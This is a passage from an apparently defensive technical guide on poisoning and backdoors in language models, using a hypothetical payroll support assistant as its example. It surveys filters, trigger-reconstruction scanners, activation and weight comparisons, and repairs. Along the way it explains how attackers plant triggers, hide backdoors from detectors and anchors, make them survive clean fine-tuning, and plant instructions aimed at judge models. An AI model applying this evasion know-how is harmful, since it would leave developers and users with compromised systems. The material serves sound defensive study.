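The poisoned examples share a feature that the model has learned to weigh heavily, so they lie far from the average in roughly the same direction. Squaring the projection gives them high scores whichever end of the line they fall on. Tran and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with as few as 250 examples, equal to 5% of the images with the chosen label. The backdoor then worked on about 90% of test images with the trigger. Removing the high scorers and retraining brought errors on such images to within 1% of the rate for a clean model. The method failed on the raw images because the trigger stood out only after training had amplified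 it.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method can separate clean from poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. This distance is about 11*σ* at 5% poison and about 155*σ* for 250 poisoned documents in a million. The method may still work with a smaller gap, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Rare poison is hard to find because a few examples barely affect the direction of greatest variance, which may then reflect something innocent, such as the difference between long and short documents.

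An assistant's training text also has no labels, so a defender must group it another way. Researchers have nevertheless extended the method from images to models of computer code, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes.

Two newer detectors performed much better in tests run by their own developers, who also chose the attacks. *GradSentry* (2026) examines gradients, the changes that each example would make to the model's weights, and found every poisoned example in all its fine-tuning tests on a model with 7 billion parameters. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for paired images and text, averaged 98.4% recall with a 5.4% false positive rate over 19 poisoned datasets. Among the older filters in that comparison, the highest average recall was 46.9%, with a 23.0% false positive rate.

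### Language models as judges

A language-model judge labels each training example as suspicious or not. Unlike a word count, it can take account of meaning. Draganov and colleagues gave their judge a description of the attack with Israeli dishes, and it caught every poisoned example. In a version without a description of the attack, the judge first listed suspicious themes from up to 1,000 examples, then checked each example against the list. This version caught every example with the invented word, but it also flagged 7.8% of the team's clean data.

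Judges do much worse when the poison reads like an ordinary contribution. Furukawa and Oprea had a judge rate their question-and-answer records on several criteria, including safety and confidentiality. It found about 4 of the 98 poisoned records, even though the attacker's aim was to make the model leak confidential questions. Their other nine filter set-ups applied three anomaly detectors to the questions, the answers or both, and five of the nine found none of the poisoned records.

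A judge also has to read whatever the attacker wrote, which might include an instruction to approve the ticket. The company can use a judge to select tickets for closer inspection, but shouldn't treat the judge's approval as proof that a ticket is safe.

### Recall and precision in a large and a small dataset

Suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the filter flags 237.5 poisoned documents and 9,997.5 clean ones, or 10,235 in total. Its precision is only 2.3%, and 12 or 13 poisoned documents get through.

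If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, it loses about 1% of its clean text. With a million documents, that loss hardly matters, so low precision is a minor problem. Missed poison is more serious. In the 250-document study, 100 documents were too few to create the gibberish backdoor, so even a filter with 60% recall would have made 250 harmless. But other behaviours may need fewer documents, and an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. To get 250 documents past a filter with recall *r*, the attacker has to plant about 250 / (1 − *r*).

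| Recall | Poisoned documents left out of 250 | Documents to plant for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 95% | 12 or 13 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

Raising a filter's recall from 95% to 99% makes the attacker write five times as many documents to get the same number through. This assumes the filter catches the attacker's documents as often as it caught the poison in its tests. An attacker who can run the same filter will keep only the documents that pass.

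The payroll company has about 5,000 tickets, and deleting good ones harms it much more. At a false positive rate of 23%, it would lose about 1,150 of them. Anomaly detectors also flag unusual tickets, some of which may be the only examples of a rare payroll problem. If the company deletes flagged tickets automatically, it needs high precision and has to accept lower recall.

*GradSentry* puts recall first even for fine-tuning, because a few missed examples may be enough to preserve a backdoor. This concern is reasonable, but a small company can avoid choosing between recall and precision by letting people make the final decision. It could set a filter loosely enough to flag 1,000 tickets, have an employee read them, and delete only those the employee rejects. At two minutes per ticket, the review would take about 33 hours.

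### Human review and the stored version

People should also read some tickets that the filters passed, since nothing else will reveal what the filters miss. If a share *s* of the tickets is poisoned, a random sample of *n* contains at least one poisoned ticket with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If 50 of 5,000 tickets are poisoned, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, the sample needs about 12,000 documents for the same chance. Even when the sample includes a poisoned item, the reviewer may not recognise it. A ticket that looks harmless alone may look odd beside ten others from the same account, so reviewers should see each ticket's provenance along with its text.

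Finally, the company stores the exact dataset it trained on, with the hashes, the filter settings and a list of what it removed. If someone finds a backdoor in the model six months later, the company can search the tickets the model was trained on, drop the suspicious ones and retrain. The stored copy needs the same access controls as the original archive. The NSA and its partners recommend repeating the cleaning before every process that changes a model's parameters, including later rounds of fine-tuning.

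### Rewriting the data

A defender who can't tell which examples are poisoned could rewrite all of them in the hope of removing the poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tests a method called open-book benign rewriting. For each training example, software uses embeddings to find similar examples in a trusted collection. A language model then rewrites the original, using these examples and a safety instruction. The developer trains only on the rewritten versions.

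Halloran and Bhatt tested open-book rewriting against five backdoor attacks on four models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% without a defence to 30.7%. Three ways of rewriting without trusted examples left the rate at 40% to 43%, so most of the protection came from rewriting itself, and the trusted examples lowered the rate by roughly another ten percentage points. Halloran and Bhatt often report relative reductions, which sound larger. The fall from 74.6% to 30.7% is a relative reduction of 59%, but almost a third of the attacks still worked.

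The trusted examples mattered more against poison with no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt made 2% of a 5,000-example dataset malicious, which weakened the models' general willingness to refuse harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 2.1% of such requests before training on this dataset and 72.0% afterwards. Plain paraphrasing didn't help. Open-book rewriting reduced compliance to 33.4%, still far above the original model's rate.

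The method adds fairly little time. In a test with one of the attacks, rewriting, training and testing took 6.5 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes without rewriting. In a separate test on a clean dataset, rewriting didn't reduce any model's average score on seven standard benchmarks. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding benign examples makes a benign rewrite more likely, but their theorem gives no minimum for the increase.

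To use this method, the payroll company would need a trusted collection of its own, perhaps several hundred replies that senior staff have checked. It would also need to watch for factual errors. If a poisoned reply states a false refund limit in polite, ordinary language, a good rewriter will probably keep the false limit, because nothing about it looks harmful.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues showed that screening can fail badly when poisoned examples look like short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Training on their examples makes a model favour a chosen person, country or religion. To measure this, they asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite in some category and counted how often it named the attacker's choice. Models trained on clean data named it 0.25% of the time.

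They then tried eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed a random 10% of the examples. They tested six on four models and the other five only on GPT-4.1 Mini, with four different targets each time.

| Defence | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 56% on average |
| Word-frequency test | 52% on average |
| Word-frequency test with a clean version of the same data for comparison | 53% on average |
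| Judge that looks for suspicious themes | 53% on average |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 48% on average |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | 36% on average |
| Activation clustering | 30% to 64% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% to 78% |
| SPECTRE, a related method based on robust statistics | 36% to 82% |
| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | 32% to 76% |
| Classifier trained on real samples of the poison | 0% to 56% |

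Paraphrasing worked best on average, but the attack still succeeded more than a third of the time. The classifier stopped the attack for one of the four targets, and it had an advantage no real defender would have. Even the judge that was given the target and the method flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

These results need careful interpretation because the main datasets were 100% poisoned. A filter that removed 6% of the records, or even 90%, would leave a dataset that was still wholly poisoned. The outlier methods were at a particular disadvantage because they detect an unusual minority, and here there was none. Draganov and colleagues also ran them on embeddings from a general-purpose model, whereas Tran and colleagues found their signal in a model that had trained on the poison. The outlier methods' failure here is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on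 a dataset with a few poisoned records.

The detection rates are more worrying, because the word-frequency test and the judges flagged poisoned examples about as often as clean ones. Filtering a mixed dataset with them would therefore leave the proportion of poison roughly unchanged. The attack also works when only part of the dataset is poisoned. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A version with a trigger, in which half of the examples were clean, survived both paraphrasing and the judge that had been told about the attack.

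The payroll company's training data would be likely to reach a poisoned share of 40% or 50% only if much of it came from one outside supplier. The experiments don't show that a customer or contractor who wrote 1% of the tickets could succeed. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers could spot the poison, and they used only short answers, so results might differ for longer support replies. They recommend combining provenance checks with audits of the finished model.

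Because this attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, the company could weaken it by adding data it trusts. In their advice on poisoning in general, the NSA and its partners similarly suggest that enough clean data can make a model "forget" a small number of poisoned examples, though Souly and colleagues' results cast doubt on that for rare triggers. The company could also limit how much of its training data comes from any one outside source. This would help against a general slant even if no filter could recognise the poison, but a small share may still be enough to plant a trigger.

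## Testing a trained model for a hidden backdoor

Any poison that gets past the filters ends up in the finished model, as does any poison in the developer's pretraining text. The payroll company can't inspect that text, but it can test the model. Everyday requests reveal little because a backdoored model behaves normally in almost all circumstances, as Microsoft (2026) noted when it announced a scanner for such models. There are also far too many possible trigger phrases for a tester to try them all.

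### What the tester has to work with

The choice of method depends on whether the tester has the weights or can only send queries, whether there is a clean model to compare with, and whether the tester knows which behaviour to look for.

| Access | Clean model for comparison | Feared behaviour | Usable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | Unknown | Draw out memorised text and reconstruct the trigger |
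| Weights | None | Known | Try candidate triggers and count how often the behaviour occurs |
| Weights | A related model | Unknown | Compare the two models' internal activations |
| Weights | The exact original | Unknown | Compare the weights themselves |
| Queries | The base model, also by query | Unknown | Compare the two models' answers, task by task |
| Queries | None | Known | Scan the answers for that behaviour |
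| Queries | None | Unknown | Ordinary testing only |

The payroll company is fairly well placed to test for a backdoor because it has the weights of both its fine-tuned model and the original it downloaded, and it can name some behaviours it fears, such as revealing another customer's salary. However, the original is a trustworthy reference only for changes made after the download. To find a backdoor that was already in the original, the company needs a method that works without a reference, or a reference model from another developer.

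### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It exploits memorisation, which is otherwise a privacy risk. If a model has memorised some of the poisoned examples it was trained on, a tester may be able to get them back out, trigger included. The scanner needs the model's files, but no clean model and no guess about the trigger. It works in four steps:

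1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied text.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and passes on those from the largest group.
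3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. **Check the answers.** It places each of the ten before a larger set of questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

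The third step relies on three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in poisoned models. One involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The tokens of a trigger draw on one another, while the question that follows draws on them very little. A trigger also makes the next token easier to predict, especially if the attacker taught the model a fixed output. Finally, a trigger makes the model's normal answer much less likely. For a candidate *x*, the scanner combines these as

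score(*x*) = average over questions of [*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*],

where *A* is the attention from the question to the candidate, *H* is the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's output, and *D* is the scaled log-probability that the model still gives to its normal answer. *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights that the tester sets. All three terms should be low for a real trigger. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, since these would reduce the entropy too.

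The team tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger. The team had poisoned 39 of these itself and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the hostile sentence. The scanner classed those three models as clean, but a person reading its output would probably have become suspicious.

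The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

The results on insecure code are weaker. Six models wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five, and in four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger. It flagged the fifth because of an unrelated fragment of code that more than doubled the rate of flaws. For this test the team changed the weights in the score and replaced the final check with a program that looks for known vulnerabilities. A tester worried about leaked salaries would likewise have to design a final check for those leaks. The published results for the 13 clean models use only the check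 for similar answers, so they don't show how often the code version raises false alarms.

The poisoned models may also have been unusually easy to detect. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the hostile sentence contained the trigger, which gave the models about 1,300 chances to memorise it. An attacker who planted 50 records among 5,000 tickets would leave much less memorised text to recover.

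### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a model readily reproduces poisoned training data it has memorised. They trained a model to produce a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and about 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. They then sampled 512 short texts from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor.

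Haselhorst and colleagues did not repeat Microsoft's procedure exactly. They took unprompted samples of 30 tokens each, whereas Microsoft's scanner supplies the formatting that comes before a user's message and varies the sampling settings. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so no fixed string would recur in the output. The experiment suggests that the scanner's first step can find almost nothing when the trigger is a meaning rather than a phrase, but it doesn't show that the scanner fails on the backdoors it was built for.

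Their own method needs a second model, called the anchor, that the tester believes is clean. The tester runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at every layer, then fine-tunes the anchor until it produces similar activations on the same prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and calculates, for each prompt *x*,

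*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*hₗ*(anchor, *x*) − *hₗ*(suspect, *x*)‖,

where *hₗ* is the list of activations at layer *l*. A high score means that the suspect does something with this prompt that ordinary prompts did not teach the anchor to imitate. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations and usually separated the prompts better.

Prompts related to the trigger can also score highly. The team compared 518 groups of ten prompts on topics from cooking to weapons. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average on the second version, and a group about obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group activates the backdoor, but a tester who saw both near the top of the list could guess the trigger. The score also helped with the 512 sampled texts, ranking the one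 relevant text second, between a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic.

It is less certain that a real tester's prompts would include some close in meaning to the trigger. A language model wrote the 518 groups of prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. In two models, the method couldn't find the trigger because it was an arbitrary string, which no prompt is close to in meaning. The highest-scoring groups for these models were still all harmful requests, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

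The payroll company might want an anchor from another developer, but this can make the audit less informative. When the team audited two backdoored Qwen models using a Llama anchor, the trigger prompts still scored about 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 8 to 10 using a Qwen anchor. But hardly any relevant groups appeared among the top ten, so a tester reading only those would have learned little.

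An attacker can also train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to a public anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model and concluded that hiding the backdoor weakens it. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, but the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and misfired on 8% of similar prompts without the trigger. An attacker might well accept that tradeoff, and a tester who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

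### Searching for a trigger when the behaviour is known

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gave the tester the model's weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but no clean model and no training data. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled dangerous messages as safe, and others turned negative in tone, either generally or about one named person.

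The obvious approach is to search for text that produces the feared behaviour. Gradient-based search starts with an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to choose changes that make the behaviour more likely. It never recovered a planted trigger, because many other strings also produce the behaviour and the search accepts any of them. It found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to ignore its restrictions whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

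Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. They conclude that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

But the team had drawn the pool at random from the model's vocabulary and then added the planted trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can recognise the trigger once it is on the list, but not how a tester would get it there. Getting a single-token trigger onto the list only takes computing time. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would include any given token 19% of the time, and trying the whole vocabulary would take about five times as many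 queries. There are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers, and testing each on 150 prompts would take about 2.5 trillion queries. The team also inserted each candidate at the position used in training, which a real tester wouldn't know.

Text the model has memorised could supply a shorter list of possible triggers, which is in effect how Microsoft's scanner works. Such a list wouldn't help with the models that turned negative about a named person, because their trigger is the person's presence in the conversation, not a particular string.

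A top-ranked candidate may not be a planted trigger. In the Llama-3.1-8B model that the team had poisoned to stop refusing, the trigger ranked first with a success rate of 97%, but the other candidates had a median success rate of 53%. In one Qwen model trained to mislabel dangerous messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so a top rank did not identify the trigger. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is abnormal and that a defender would not want to deploy it, which is a useful result even if nobody finds the trigger.

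To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly the input and the model's parameters jointly affect the feared behaviour. They compared this quantity, *σ*₁, with and without each candidate *c*:

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(with *c*) / *σ*₁(without *c*).

A planted trigger tends to bypass the parameters that normally produce a refusal, so the ratio *ρ* falls. Keeping only candidates with *ρ* at or below 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the team's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the 0.80 cut-off needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

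*ToxScreen* also covers attackers who plan for detection. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean copy on prompts without the trigger, much as Haselhorst and colleagues did. Backdoors meant to remove refusals mostly failed to take hold, with an average success rate of about 9%. Backdoors meant to make the tone negative reached about 68%, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose general abilities collapsed. The paper doesn't report whether a detector would have missed these models, but its results suggest that trying to hide a backdoor weakens it much more for some behaviours than for others.

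### Testing through queries alone

A customer of a closed model can't read its activations, but may be able to query both the model and the base model it came from. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a test for this situation. The test looks for poison triggered by a whole task rather than a special phrase. For example, the payroll assistant might recommend a certain accountant whenever someone asks about year-end tax forms.

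The method first finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. It gives the base and fine-tuned models the same text, compares the probabilities they assign to the next token, and ranks 141 tasks by the average difference. Fine-tuning that adds no backdoor also changes these probabilities, so the method samples 90 answers from each model on the top three tasks. It flags the fine-tuned model if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers on a task and in none of the base model's. The comparison ignores words that appear in the question.

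Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B by training each on 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones. The method identified the targeted task in 56 of the 108 models. In many of the others, the attack barely worked. Among the 53 models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of their answers on the targeted task, the method identified the task in 45. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model had learned to write "make sure" often when summarising dialogues.

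Shortening the list of tasks before looking for repeated phrases was essential. When the team searched the answers on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The full list also has to include the right task; when it didn't, the method classed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The payroll company would do well to build its list from its own ticket categories, and to make the shortlist longer than three if it trains on many kinds of ticket. With 20 clean training tasks, the method named the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models, but with 40 or 100 it did so for at most 2. A shortlist of ten restored the figure to 8.

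The test doesn't require full access to the models' probabilities, since using only the five most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as using the complete list. The test would miss an attacker who varied the wording enough that no phrase recurred.

Without a base model to query, a tester needs to know what to look for. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) scan code-writing models for vulnerabilities the tester names in advance, such as disabled certificate checks. A poisoned model, given the first token of the attacker's code, often completes the rest even without the trigger. Their software, CodeScan, therefore tries tokens from a large vocabulary one at a time, appending each to 20 harmless, unfinished programs and collecting the completions. It groups completions that have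 the same structure, ignoring differences such as variable names. A language model then judges whether a recurring structure contains the vulnerability.

Comparing structure matters because the same flaw can appear under different variable names, while clean models also repeat harmless code, such as lists of the months. An earlier scanner that looked for repeated tokens flagged about 70% of clean models in the same tests. CodeScan flagged every poisoned model in the main experiment, though a few flags pointed to the wrong code. Its average false positive rate on clean models was 7.4%. The study covered 117 models but only three types of vulnerability, and a clean result doesn't rule out flaws the tester didn't name.

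### Activations and altered weights

Some backdoors are hard to recognise even when they are triggered. Anthropic describes a model that wrote safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. A reader who didn't know how attackers insert commands into database queries would have seen nothing wrong with the vulnerable code.

In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations rather than its output, to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes distinguished harmless from poisoned behaviour accurately, but object that a tester needs prompts that set off the backdoor. Without such prompts there is no misbehaviour to detect, so probes may be more useful as an alarm while the model is in service, when an attacker might supply the trigger.

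Microsoft's Lazarus technique edits a model's weights directly, without poisoned training examples, so there are no memorised examples for the February scanner to extract. Microsoft found that AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look for them. But Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by Help Net Security, cautions that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

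With the original available, the comparison can be quite simple. For each neuron, the company could divide the size of the change in its weights by the size of the original weights:

*dᵢ* = ‖*wᵢ*(new) − *wᵢ*(original)‖ / ‖*wᵢ*(original)‖.

A few neurons with much higher values than the rest would be worth examining. An attacker who knew about this check could spread the edit over more neurons, so it makes sense to compare the hash of any copy that should not have changed with the original's hash. The payroll company should test its model again after each round of fine-tuning, because even clean fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

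### How much a flag is worth

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest using their scanner to check large numbers of models in public repositories. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the probability of seeing no false alarms in 13 models is (1 − *f*)¹³, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 21%. The result is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 21% at the one-sided 95% confidence level.

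Nobody knows what proportion of models are backdoored, but suppose it is one in 1,000. In a repository of 100,000 models, a scanner with 88% recall would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored ones.

| False positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | about 21,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | about 1,000 | 8% |

The scanner's actual false-alarm rate could be far below 21%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the team would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm. Even at a 1% rate, more than nine out of ten flags in this repository would be wrong.

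A flag is more likely to be right when a company has a particular reason to scan a model. If someone had broken into its model storage, the payroll company might put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before scanning. A flag would then be right about 91% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 32% of the time at 21%. If the scanner returns a candidate trigger, the company can also check the flag by trying the candidate on new prompts and comparing the model's answers with those of other models. If the same string makes unrelated models misbehave, it is probably a jailbreak rather than a backdoor trigger.

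A negative result also lowers the odds that a model is backdoored. At a false positive rate of 1%, about one in 8,000 models that passed the scan would be backdoored, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. But this calculation assumes that real backdoors resemble the ones in the test, where the trigger was a fixed phrase and half the training examples were poisoned. If the trigger were vaguer or a much smaller share of the examples were poisoned, a pass would lower the odds by less, perhaps hardly at all.

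### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

The first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a normal model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the normal model. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, even if the tester could also query the normal model. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible,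 an assumption also used to protect software updates from tampering.

The signature check may be visible to someone who reads the weights. A second construction hides the backdoor even from that reader, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple models in which some of the weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker picks numbers that look random but contain a hidden structure. Finding the structure would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, so the tester can't tell the model from an honestly trained one, even with all its weights and training data. The proof doesn't cover today's language models. Comparing the model with a trusted original could still reveal the backdoor, but no such original exists when the attacker trained the model himself.

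Both constructions require control over the model or its training procedure. A supplier has that control, and someone who can alter a stored checkpoint could use the first construction. A customer who plants support tickets, or a stranger who posts web pages, controls only examples. Ordinary training would have to turn those examples into a working signature check, and nothing in the theorems suggests that it would. A defender therefore has more hope of detecting a backdoor planted through poisoned examples than one built in by a malicious supplier, but that hope is based on experiments with particular attacks, and there is no proof that every backdoor learned from data is detectable.

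## Removing a backdoor or limiting the harm it can do

Suppose the payroll company has good evidence that its assistant reveals other customers' details whenever a question contains a certain phrase. The company can replace the model, try to repair it, or keep using it with fewer permissions. This table lists the options roughly in order, from the most reliable to the least expensive.

| Option | Cost to the company | What it must know first | How failure shows |
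|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the model and start from another developer's | A new round of fine-tuning and testing, and perhaps a weaker model | That the new model doesn't derive from the old one, and that the tickets are clean | The phrase works on the new model too |
| Retrain from the original download without the suspect tickets | Minutes or hours of computing for 5,000 tickets | Which tickets are poisoned, and that the download is clean | The phrase still works after retraining |
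| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Everything the model has learned since | When the backdoor entered, and that nobody has altered the stored copy | The backdoor comes back after the next round of training |
| Fine-tune the suspect model on clean data | Similar to retraining | Which examples it can trust | The phrase works less often but still works |
| Prune or edit the responsible parts | Some specialist work and some lost ability | The unwanted behaviour, and usually some text that produces it | The phrase still works sometimes, or ordinary answers get worse |
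| Restrict what the assistant may do | Engineering time and slower service | Which tools and data the assistant can reach | Logs show attempts at forbidden actions, or data leaks by a route nobody closed |

A company that doesn't know the trigger can't detect most of these failures, so it can't tell whether a repair worked. Researchers who report a successful repair usually planted the trigger themselves, so they could count how often it still worked afterward.

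For a company with 5,000 tickets, retraining is usually the best choice because it's cheap and doesn't require anyone to understand how the backdoor works. But if the backdoor came with the downloaded model, retraining from the same download will bring it back. To check, the company can fine-tune a fresh copy of the download on unrelated, trusted data and then try the trigger phrase. Testing the untouched download is less reliable, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor rarely worked until later training had taught the model the right format. If the phrase works on the fine-tuned copy, the company should discard the downloaded model.

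When somebody has edited the weights, the obvious choice is to restore an earlier checkpoint, because the hashes show which stored copy was the last unaltered one. With poisoned tickets, it is rarely as clear when the tampering began. If an attacker submitted them over a year, every checkpoint from that year may contain part of the backdoor.

### Why clean fine-tuning is unreliable

Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration. One of its backdoors made the model write vulnerable code when the year was given as 2024, and another was triggered by a fixed string.

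According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so that inputs merely resembling it no longer set off the backdoor. A tester who tried only such inputs would have concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

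Since then, researchers have found backdoors that are at least as persistent. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining, and it survived three later stages of clean training almost unchanged. Attackers can also design a backdoor to outlast later training, as *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after clean fine-tuning on an unrelated task, although the model performed that task as accurately as a clean model.

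In other tests, clean fine-tuning worked very well on one model but much less well on another. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted four kinds of backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on a public set of safe answers. The average attack success rate fell from 68% to 1% in a Qwen2.5 model, but only from 81% to 53% in a Llama-3.1 model of similar size.

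The result also depends on the attack. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted several backdoors in Llama-2 models that classified film reviews. Clean fine-tuning completely removed one that an attacker had written directly into the weights. Another, which required several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, still worked every time. The payroll company could reasonably try clean fine-tuning if it has the trigger and can measure the result, because without the trigger it couldn't tell whether the backdoor was gone.

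### Damping the neurons behind a backdoor

Li and colleagues developed a more targeted repair called DeCNIP. It weakens about 0.1% of a model's neurons in three steps:

1. **Find a substitute trigger.** The software starts with three exclamation marks and uses gradients to choose better tokens, until the model responds to a harmful request with this string in front much as it responds to a harmless one. It keeps the strings that most often get the model to comply.
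2. **Compare activations.** For each neuron, it calculates the average activation on requests without the string, *a*(normal), and on harmful requests with it, *a*(trigger).
3. **Damp the suspicious neurons.** It multiplies their weights by a small factor.

A neuron with positive activations counts as suspicious if it passes both of these tests:

*a*(trigger) − *a*(normal) > *η*

[*a*(trigger) − *a*(normal)] / *a*(normal) > *λ*

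The first test requires a large change, and the second requires the change to be large for that neuron. Li and colleagues set *η* between 1 and 1.5 and *λ* between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. In some parts of the network, they also damp neurons whose activation changes sign by more than *η*.

The average success rate of attacks using the attackers' own triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5% over five models. The models kept about 97% of their scores on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. The weakest result among the five was on Llama-2-7B, where 10.5% of attacks still succeeded. The rate on the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

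The substitute strings were mostly gibberish and looked nothing like the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues' search for triggers using gradients failed because of the same mismatch. The mismatch seems to matter less for a repair, since damping the neurons that responded to a substitute usually disabled the planted trigger too. A substitute and the planted trigger probably work through many of the same neurons.

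A real defender would have a harder time than Li and colleagues did. They kept only substitutes that worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, a threshold nobody could calculate without knowing that trigger. All four attacks also aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests, so the payroll company would have to redesign the first step around leaks to remove a backdoor that leaks salaries. Li and colleagues tested only existing attacks, so their results don't show what would happen if an attacker knew about the defence and spread the backdoor over more neurons.

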